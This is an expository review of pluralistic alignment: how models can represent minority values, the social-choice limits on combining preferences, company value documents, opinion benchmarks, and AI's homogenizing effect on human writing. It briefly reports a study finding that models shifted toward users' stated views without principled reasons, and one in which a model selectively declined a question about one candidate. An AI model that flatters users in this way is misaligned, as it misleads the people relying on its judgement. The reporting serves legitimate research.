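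Steerable pluralism requires the model to answer faithfully from a given perspective when asked. A tester might request advice for a parent who believes that children who provide care deserve repayment, then have people rate whether the answer follows from that belief. Groups are harder to test than principles because their members disagree, so a request to answer as a farmer would has no single faithful answer. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes.

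Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. One measure of the gap is total variation distance, where p_i is the population's share for answer i and q_i is the model's:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

For the model that always recommends equal shares, this is ½ (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45, so 45% of its answers would have to change. The same model may still be perfectly steerable if it argues for the carer whenever a user asks it to.

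Total variation changes little when a model drops a small group's view. A model that answers 65/35/0 is only 0.15 away from the population, although it omits the carer's claim entirely. KL divergence from the population to the model, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a possible measure, has the opposite weakness. It is infinite whenever the model omits a view completely, whether 1% or 45% of people hold it. Their list also includes the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are and therefore suits opinions on a scale.

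No single model can do well on everything, as four imaginary ones illustrate:

| Model's behaviour | Coverage of each answer | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends equal shares | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| Draws one view at random, in proportion to its support | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sets out all three views every time | 3/3 | 1 |
| Agrees with whatever view the user states | 1/3 | 0, if every user states one |

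The distance is 1 because nobody in the population answered by listing three views. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict and recommend them for different uses.

### Arguments for pluralism

One argument for representing minority views is respect for persons. Someone who favours the carer has a reason, perhaps years of unpaid work, and training a model on average preferences treats that person's disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues treat it as information, and add that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to calling the usual averaging of preferences "democratic", because it obscures legitimate differences between people and groups.

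The argument from legitimacy starts from the fact that many people use the same system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that nobody has a theory that would justify building one set of norms into a system for everyone, because reasonable people disagree deeply about norms. Without that justification, the system's constraints may give some people illegitimate authority over others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a separate goal from alignment and defines it as the public's recognition that power over it is justified. Its main precedent is social media, where useful services still provoked a backlash because private companies were deciding what people could say. This is a good argument for giving the public a say in the rules, but it doesn't select any of the three standards, since a properly chosen citizens' panel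 could decide that a model should give only the majority's answer.

Dissent also helps people find mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three consult the same model and repeat its answer, the majority is right only as often as the model, which is 70% of the time if the model is as accurate as each adviser was. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which exposure to diverse ideas improved deliberation. This benefit depends on people hearing the reasons for a view, so a model that returned one unexplained opinion at random would help little.

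Finally, a compromise can do harm if people mistake it for everyone's view. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls this "alignment-induced consensus", in which models write polished reconciliations of views that remain opposed, or use abstractions that leave open whose interests must yield. For example, a model might advise the parent to "Divide the estate fairly, taking everyone's needs and contributions into account". All three camps could accept that sentence, but it hides the choice the parent has to make, since giving the carer more means giving the others less.

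### Right answers and harmful views

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not reflect aggregated human preferences, even where people agree. They instead propose a fixed floor: a model should aim for competence, meaning advice that works, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, they welcome pluralism in customs, in language, and in disputes such as growth versus conservation, where no external benchmark favours one side. They recommend Overton pluralism for such disputes, so they would probably treat the inheritance question as many pluralists would.

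Their objection is strongest on questions of fact. They cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it, and as reasonable if large parts of the population would, so a widespread error could pass either test. They do allow extra restrictions and, to avoid false balance, suggest stating how much support each answer has. It would be simpler to judge factual claims by evidence alone and use popular support only for values, but many opinions contain both factual claims and values. A parent may favour equal shares because they believe unequal wills cause family quarrels, and a model can present that opinion while correcting the claim about quarrels if it is wrong.

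Harmful views are harder to handle, partly because many are not minority views. Kazeev and Phan report that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They conclude that a model matched to world opinion must either endorse practices that AI companies publicly reject or override the people it is supposed to represent. Sorensen and colleagues also allow top-down safety limits, so both sides accept that some views should be excluded. They disagree about how much these limits should dominate the design and what justifies them.

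The proposed floor rules out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. By their own figures, physical punishment in the home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations. Lawfulness therefore doesn't protect the people at risk. Kazeev and Phan define it as the predictable and impartial application of rules, and a cruel law can meet that definition. Evidence of harm to children counts against physical punishment on grounds of competence. But no measurement establishes that people of different castes should be free to marry, which requires a moral premise such as equal rights. Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion. This is a good defence of accuracy, but a premise about equal rights would need a separate defence.

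### Proportional answers and personal answers

Critics also say that matching a population's shares entrenches its majority. Suppose that one in ten people who ask about inheritance adopt whatever the model recommends. If it always recommends equal shares, support for them rises from 55% to 59.5% after one round. If its recommendations match the population's views, the split stays the same on average. Giving all three views equal exposure lowers the majority's share to 52.8% and raises the share favouring the carer to 16.8%. Matching therefore preserves the present division without enlarging the majority, but it gives very little exposure to an idea that one person in a thousand holds, even if the idea is good.

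Preserving the present division of opinion can be harmful. Kazeev and Phan report that in the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They regard this tolerance of bribery as a sensible adaptation to bad institutions, and argue that a model that reproduced it would help those institutions survive. Defenders of distributional pluralism can reply that it is mainly for simulating people, for example to try out a survey before paying for it, and that a simulation should include the bad attitudes.

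A random draw also does little for a person who asks only once. Parents gain nothing from knowing that the next thousand users will get a representative mix, and a proportional draw matches fewer people's own views than the majority's answer would. One result from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, does favour the draw. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, among rules that use only people's rankings of three or more options, lotteries over people's favourites are the only ones that never reward misreporting and never pick something that everyone likes less than an alternative. Those properties matter when people compete over a shared decision, but a parent who wants advice would do better with a model that sets out the views or asks which principle matters most.

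Personalized answers don't leave the view a user sees to chance, but they can isolate people from one another. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that users see single answers, never the whole distribution. If a model agrees with whatever view each user states, its answers match the population perfectly, but nobody encounters an objection. They want models to mark a view as one among several, point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change position only when given a reason. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved toward the user's view but seldom revised their positions on principled grounds.

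Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which revisions are principled, and that this judgement is open to the same disputes. Their remedy also suits some requests better than others. A parent deciding on a will may benefit from hearing the poorest child's case, but someone who wants a funeral speech in their own religious tradition does not need objections from other faiths.

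### Tasks where sameness is a merit

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) surveys research on output diversity and argues that whether variety is good or bad depends on the task's purpose. On factual questions, answers that differ in substance are usually errors. In safety, a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording and grants it in another has failed. Sameness is a fault in creative work, where users want something new, and in the portrayal of people, where it erases some groups and stereotypes others.

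One conversation about a will can involve all of these. Parents in the same jurisdiction should get the same account of what inheritance law allows, and every user who wants help forging a signature should get a refusal. The moral question of what to leave to whom calls for several views, and a letter explaining the decision to the children should not read like everyone else's. Dhingra's example is a question about severe chronic pain, where answers should give the same safe doses but offer a wide range of treatments. Even within a task, sameness may matter at only one level. For example, two programs can use different code as long as they produce the same correct result.

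Improving one kind of output can damage another. Dhingra cites work in which reward models trained for safety penalised African American English, so training for consistent safety also discouraged a dialect. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but make diagnosis less accurate. The survey identifies such conflicts but proposes no rule for resolving them. A single diversity score for a whole model therefore means little. Testers need to state the purpose of each prompt and test representation only on prompts where views may legitimately differ.

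### Choosing the population

The figures of 55, 30 and 15% describe one population, and another would have different figures. Suppose that this population is a country of 80 million people and that a neighbouring country of 20 million gives the carer more weight. Suppose also that half of the model's users live in each country.

| Population | Equal shares | More to the poorest | More to the carer |
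|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Smaller country | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Both countries | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| The model's users | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% |

The carer's claim has the least support in the larger country but the most among users. A tester could therefore report that the same answers neglect a minority or the largest group, depending on which population the tester chooses. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population should be the target for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but leave the question open.

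If developers don't decide how a model should represent minority views, the training process determines it by default. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that preference tuning aligns a model with the people who rated its answers, who may not resemble the population. Kazeev and Phan use this fact to dispute the claim that preference tuning is democratic, since it reflects only the preferences that developers happened to sample within their annotation budget.

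A country's population is a sensible reference group for a public service that its taxpayers fund, and the world's population is sensible for rules that apply everywhere. Counting users respects the people who rely on the product, but it leaves out anyone who can't afford it or whose language it handles badly. Counting the people affected is often the fairest choice and the hardest to carry out. For example, children have the most at stake in a dispute about physical punishment, but surveys of adults don't include them.

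Giving everyone equal weight is also a choice. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" of people whose judgements a model should satisfy, and suggest that an online community could fill its jury with the users who are harassed most. Such a jury would be deliberately unrepresentative, which is defensible if it decides what counts as harassment, but less so if it decides which political opinions are reasonable.

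### Combining preferences into one answer

Even when the population is fixed, its members may have no collective preference. Suppose 40% of people rank equal shares first, the poorest child second and the carer third. Another 35% rank the poorest child first, the carer second and equal shares third, and the remaining 25% rank the carer first, equal shares second and the poorest child third. Then 65% prefer equal shares to favouring the poorest child, 75% prefer favouring the poorest child to favouring the carer, and 60% prefer favouring the carer to equal shares. Whichever option the model recommends, a majority would therefore prefer another.

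Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
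- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count, which reward models approximate, gives up the condition about pairs.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) mentions similar impossibility results for democratic alignment and goes further, claiming that a single system cannot be fair to everyone with a stake in it. Arrow's theorem is weaker than that claim because it leaves many workable rules, each of which violates some condition, and developers can say which condition they gave up and why. The theorem also applies only where one answer must serve everyone. Parents dividing separate estates can each follow their own principle, and a steerable model can help all of them.

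Some decisions can't be split in this way. A software agent that pays out an estate on behalf of three quarrelling siblings has to carry out one division. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common scale for weighing them. A system that acts must still adopt a single policy, and according to the paper it can get one only by using hidden weights, breaking ties arbitrarily, or asking a person each time. Asking is practical for a will, but not for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

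Arrow's result assumes that people supply only rankings. If they also supply scores, u, on a scale that means the same for everyone, developers can use a family of formulas that Sorensen and colleagues describe:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much inequality counts against an answer. W is the ordinary mean at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the score of the worst-off person as α grows. Suppose the 55, 30 and 15% groups give a reply recommending equal shares 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, and everyone gives 6 to a reply setting out all three views. The equal-shares reply wins at α = 0, by 6.6 to 6, and loses at any α above about 0.6. The scores do not determine α. Sorensen and colleagues add that one person's 9 may not mean the same as another's, and that a rule based on the mean gives fanatics extra influence because they report extreme scores.

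### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. The stated reason is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its opinions could affect society far more than one individual could. The text names a "homogenization of views" as an outcome to avoid. It also counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, which would rule out the soothing advice to divide an estate fairly. Writing a persuasive essay on request is not dishonest under these rules, even if the essay argues for something Claude would not itself assert.

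These provisions come closest to Overton pluralism by default, with some steerability on request. They do not require answers to match the share of a population that holds each view. The aim is to avoid homogenizing what users think, so varied answers alone would not show that Claude meets it. Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but concedes that the model's behaviour might not always reflect it.

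OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company committed itself to customizability and to the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists two "user-level" rules from that period, which told models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

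According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. These are care, human agency, being honest and transparent, keeping harm to a minimum, and doing what people actually intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested opinions has probably not changed much.

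Two of the additions bear on minority views. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, which could help someone with an uncommon taste who doesn't think to state it. This guidance could also produce the isolation that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, if a model infers a user's politics and answers accordingly. The other addition makes following relevant social norms a default. Where norms differ between countries, or between a majority and a minority in one country, somebody has to decide whose norms are relevant.

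OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025). It reported that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Each participant ranked four possible replies to a prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Spec. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how this model interpreted the Spec, which may have made the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. A small group could also consistently disagree with the Spec even if most people agree with it. In a sample of 1,000, a view that 1% of people hold would have about ten supporters, too few to measure how well the Spec serves them.

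## Testing whether minority values survive in a model's answers

A model that recommends equal shares to every parent may still argue well for giving the carer more when asked, so no single test can show whether the carer's claim has survived. Researchers separately test whose opinions a model gives by default, how well it answers as a member of a group, how much its answers vary within that group, and how many views it includes in one answer.

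### Opinions by default

Surveys provide a ready-made baseline because thousands of people have already answered the questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and called the resulting test OpinionQA. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. The score for a question with N options is

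agreement = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps along the answer scale that people's answers would have to move to match the model's.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. The base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. All the models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers poorly.

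One tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically assigned a probability above 99% to a single option. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it assigned a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden. A tester who compared only the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

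Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a similar test, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions in international surveys. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but the model could still underrepresent views common in those countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans chose it, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia. Asking in Russian did not make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

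These models are now obsolete, but later models show the same political lean. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited, including Meta's Llama 4, still took left-leaning and liberal positions by default.

Default surveys test distributional pluralism. Their scores, like total variation distance, can hide the loss of a small group's view. If the public splits 45/40/10/5 over four options, a model that splits 50/45/5/0 scores 0.93 for agreement even though it never chooses the fourth option. A match with the whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equal groups in which 80% and 20% choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right.

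Multiple-choice questions also make models give opinions that users might never see. The tuned models in OpinionQA declined to answer only 1 to 2% of the time, although developers train such models to avoid taking sides. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and option orders, but left open whether the results carry over to ordinary conversation.

Models' refusals may not be random. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate how favourably voters saw the candidates in the 2024 American election. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give an estimate for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Testers should report refusals for each question, because leaving them out of the results could remove the most disputed topics.

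### Answering as a member of a group

A tester can instead test steerable pluralism by asking the model to answer as a Democrat, a Russian or a widow. Santurkar and colleagues did this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved a little closer to each group's views, but they still matched some groups much better than others.

Steering can also replace one error with another, by making a model overstate a view it had nearly left out. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of both Americans and Russians choose that answer. When the researchers asked how a Russian would respond, that probability rose to 73.9%. The probability of "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians choose, was 0.5%.

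Current models do better when they estimate percentages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's answers and the national figure, all larger than sampling noise. When the models moved their estimate for a group away from the national figure, the direction was right 87 to 88% of the time. But they left 14 to 20% of the groups exactly at the national figure. Rounding to whole percentages probably explains few of these cases, because the real differences exceeded sampling noise, which can reach five percentage points in a group of 400 people.

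Checking only whether a model gets the direction of a group difference right is a lenient test, since the model can pass while greatly exaggerating the difference. GPT-4o-mini correctly estimated that high earners worry less than the public about paying bills, but made the gap 2.5 times too large. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) report this example in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, a study of what happens when a person belongs to several groups at once.

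### Combined identities

A single round of a large American survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans, so it is tempting to simulate a thousand of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, profiles with one, two or three traits. For each profile, each model divided 1,000 imaginary respondents among the possible answers to a Pew question. They compared the results with real answers from 15 surveys from 2017 to 2021, for every group with at least 20 respondents.

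In the real data, the effects of two traits roughly add up. Suppose 50% of the public, 65% of Republicans and 40% of Black people agree with a statement. Adding the two groups' differences from the public, +15 and −10 points, to 50% predicts that 55% of Black Republicans agree. A model that ignored race would estimate about 65%.

To find out which traits a model had used, the researchers looked at its errors. When given a single trait, the model overestimates some answers and underestimates others in a pattern characteristic of that trait. If the model used both traits when given a pair, its errors should resemble the sum of the two patterns. Instead, the pattern for one trait alone was the better match in 75 to 82% of cases.

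These percentages must be compared with a baseline, because random variation affects which pattern fits best. In simulations based on GPT-4o-mini's errors, a single trait was the best match 40% of the time even when both traits counted fully, and 84% of the time when one was dropped completely. The eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on a scale where 0 means the traits were combined perfectly and 1 means one was dropped completely. With three traits, the full combination was the best match in at most 10% of cases. Telling a model to use both traits, or to reason step by step, did not help.

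The models were also poor at choosing which trait to keep. A choice counted as right if the model kept the trait of the group whose real opinions differ more from the public's. The models were right in 53.3 to 57.9% of cases, compared with 50.4 to 52.2% by chance. They kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than real opinions justified, but kept race 9.5 points and religion 5 points less often. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities 19 to 23 points too rarely, and White identity 16 points too often.

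Part of this pattern would appear even if a model picked traits at random. A minority's answers often differ from the national average more than the majority's do, so a model should keep minority traits more often than random picking would. But random picking doesn't explain the whole pattern. In another comparison that used only simulated answers, race prevailed over the other trait 39% of the time and religion 35%, both well below the half expected from random picking.

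Preference tuning does not seem to be the main cause of the bias, at least in two open models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already kept race 10.8 points less often than it should have, and tuning changed this by only 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about four points. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The test could have missed a change of up to about six points for race. Rennard and Xypolopoulos make no claim about closed models because they could not examine the base versions. The bias was milder in GPT-5.5 than in older models, but not in Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers tested both on only two of the surveys.

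Dropping a trait does not explain why the simulations are so inaccurate. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match a real two-trait group. Adding up the model's estimates for each single trait gave an error of about 25%, while adding up the real figures gave about 6%. Some of the error may reflect changes in opinion since the surveys, because the prompts did not mention a date. Even so, anyone with survey data on Black people and on Republicans could estimate the views of Black Republicans far better by addition than by asking such a model.

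### Variety within a group

A model can get a group's average right and still make all its members sound alike. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied this by asking 3,200 participants open-ended questions, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions, with 100 answers for each identity.

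The researchers first tested for misportrayal, which occurs when a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations more than members' own words. They compared the texts using six measures for each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per question. On the question of what life is like for the group in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Because all six measures use the same answers, these comparisons are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. On political questions, the effect persisted for the first two groups but mostly disappeared for White people.

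When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to the training text, which seldom identifies its authors. Text that does mention an identity may well have been written by someone outside the group.

The second fault, flattening, is a lack of variety among a group's simulated members. On a five-point scale of opinion, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. People placed their own answers on the scale, but GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may have affected this count. Measures based on the text itself also showed less variety for nearly every model and group. Simulated non-binary people repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, while the real participants included someone who uses both "he"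 and "they".

Rennard and Xypolopoulos report the opposite result, with simulated answers more spread out than the real ones. The entropy of the simulated answers was 0.18 to 0.23 higher, which corresponds to an effective number of answers about 20 to 26% higher.

The different formats probably account for much of this conflict. Wang and colleagues had each model answer as one person at a time, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked models to divide 1,000 people among the answer options. A model can hedge by spreading its estimates across the options, yet give the typical answer whenever it answers as an individual. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos did simulate individuals, the answers were more concentrated, although each result came from only about ten simulated people. The study of random numbers described earlier found a similar gap between the distributions that models can describe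 and those they can sample.

Testers should use the format in which people will use the model. Someone who plans to interview simulated customers needs to test individual answers, because a model that predicts accurate percentages may still produce interviews that are too similar. Whether the test uses individual answers or percentages, the score should reflect the spread of opinion within the group, a form of distributional pluralism, and not only the most common answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) takes this approach in comparing base and tuned models on Pew surveys.

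*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models understate people's ill will and exaggerate their good motives. The models tested include Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which rated motives on a six-point scale as simulated survey respondents. A simulated population without malice would be a poor test of a policy meant to prevent fraud, for example. People may also hide their own malice in surveys, so a simulation that matches their answers may still not match their conduct.

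### Several views in one answer

Lake and colleagues found that tuned models often present both sides of a yes-or-no question, but many disputes have more than two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested Overton pluralism by measuring how many views an answer covers, as judged by the people who hold them.

Researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4. A model's score was the average share of viewpoints it covered.

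After adjustment for differences between questions, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means full coverage. Even taken together, the eight models' answers represented only 69% of the viewpoints well. The software identified six viewpoints on gun control. Seven models covered none of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, including the view of the 61% who wanted stricter laws.

Some people with majority views also felt left out. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters, the average score was 0.48. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Low coverage therefore does not prove that a model favours the majority, since an answer can be too vague or hedged to satisfy anyone.

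The scores for rare views are especially uncertain because each question had only about 60 participants, whom the software divided into as many as 19 viewpoints. On the question about diversity programmes, it found four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only one of these, which was held by a single participant (1.7%), and that person's approval gave the model a quarter of the available credit.

Small groups can also pass the threshold by luck. Suppose everyone is equally likely to rate an answer 3 or 4. A one-person group averages 4 half the time, but a ten-person group does so only once in 1,024. A tester who wants 30 supporters of a view that 5% of people hold would need about 600 participants on that question.

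The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. For three newer ones, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. On the same 15 questions, the original models scored 0.22 to 0.36 when people rated them. The range of 0.35 to 0.41 covers all 60 questions, so it isn't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, so it can't reliably separate models whose scores differ by a few hundredths. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and to misread passages that concede a point to the other side, which is another reason for caution.

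Models also covered fewer of people's views once a user had revealed a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measured this by breaking real people's responses into separate claims and checking how many a model's answer included. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) adds that models differ in how strongly they respond to prompting, so a ranking of models under one prompt may not hold under another. Testers should ask each question neutrally, then again as users with opposing beliefs.

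Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole populations. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* surveyed research available by October 2026 and found that none of the Overton studies meeting its criteria compared countries or groups within a country. An answer that covers the main American views on inheritance could still present Muslims, for example, as all holding the same view.

### Absent, distorted or available only on request

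Dhingra separates erasure, in which a group is missing from a model's output, from stereotyping, in which the group appears in a simplified form. A model may also be able to express a view faithfully but do so only when asked. A tester can distinguish these three cases by asking for advice many times without mentioning the view, then asking the model to argue for it. People who hold the view should judge the model's argument alongside arguments by others who hold it and imitations by people who don't, without knowing who wrote which.

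| What the tester finds | Failure | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The view is missing even when requested | It never appears | Refusal rules if the model declines, training data if it can't explain the view |
| The view appears, but its holders reject the portrayal | It appears as a caricature | Text by members of the group, and measured differences between groups |
| Its holders accept the portrayal, but it is missing by default | It appears only on request | Default instructions, sampling, or a question about what the user values |

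The default survey answers from 2023 do not show which failure occurred, because either the first or the third could produce a low probability. *POW* comes closer to showing this by comparing each model's default position with the positions it will argue for. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism, but many would argue for views further left than their default. The range of views that Meta's models would argue for widened between Llama 2 and Llama 4. Such results do not easily distinguish refusal from inability, but changing a refusal rule would not teach a model a view that it can't explain.

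The two identity studies suggest different remedies for distortion. Stronger emphasis on a group's label may worsen the caricature if a model portrays the group's members as alike. But a model that disregards people's religion whenever their age is also given needs to weight religion more, in proportion to measured differences. If the base model already has one of these faults, hiring different raters for preference tuning would probably not be enough to correct it.

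These tests all examine what a model writes about values, but a model's values also affect practical work in which nobody mentions them. A model could explain the carer's claim well in a survey and still divide everything equally whenever someone asks it to draft a will. To check for this, testers could describe a family in which one child gave up work to care for a parent, request a will without naming any principle, and have people record whose claim the draft favours. They should then repeat the request without the details about the care. Equal shares in both drafts would show that the value the model explained in the survey had not affected the will.

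## Measuring the effect on people who write with AI

A model that drafts every will to divide the estate equally affects families only if parents accept its drafts. People who write with a model choose what to ask for, edit what they get and reject much of it, so the similarity of a model's unaided outputs doesn't show how similar the work people write with it will be.

In the earlier example of a free evening (eating out, a film or staying at home), people's favourites split 60/30/10 and the model's suggestions split 90/9/1. If people write about their own favourites, two people's topics differ 54% of the time. If a quarter of them take whatever the model suggests, the figure falls only to 48%. If they accept only suggestions that match what they had planned, it stays at 54%. A model can add variety when its favourites differ from people's. When asked to name a country, most American students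 named the United States and the models hardly ever did, so students who followed a model would have given more varied answers.

Researchers have to compare different people's work to detect a loss of variety. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared people who used ChatGPT with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards for prompting ideas. Each person's ideas were about as similar to one another with either tool, but ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike, which no user could have noticed from their own list.

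### Stories and ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%.

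The stories also became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one AI idea and by 0.72 when they were offered up to five. The scores of unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so if they follow a bell curve, both increases are about half a standard deviation. Offering more ideas did not clearly reduce this effect, perhaps because writers who could request five requested only 2.55 on average.

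Writers who had access to AI wrote stories about 5% closer to an AI idea than unassisted writers did. For most assisted writers, the comparison used the idea they had received, and for unassisted writers, it used a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Following an idea would not by itself make stories alike if every writer received a very different one, so the ideas must also have had something in common.

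de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen assisted piece would be more like other people's work than an unassisted one about 59% of the time.

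*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger fall in diversity, of 0.86 standard deviations, though fewer than half of its 28 studies measured diversity. Differences in method also make such figures hard to compare. A story's similarity to its group's average varies less than the similarity between two individual stories, because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual pairs. The same change in content therefore gives a larger effect size (d) when researchers compare each story with the average.

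De Rooij and Biskjaer found the effect strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, and weaker in open-ended exercises. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of an open-ended exercise. A few studies also found that people's ideas remained more alike on later tasks without AI, though Dolan reports that the researchers consider this result tentative.

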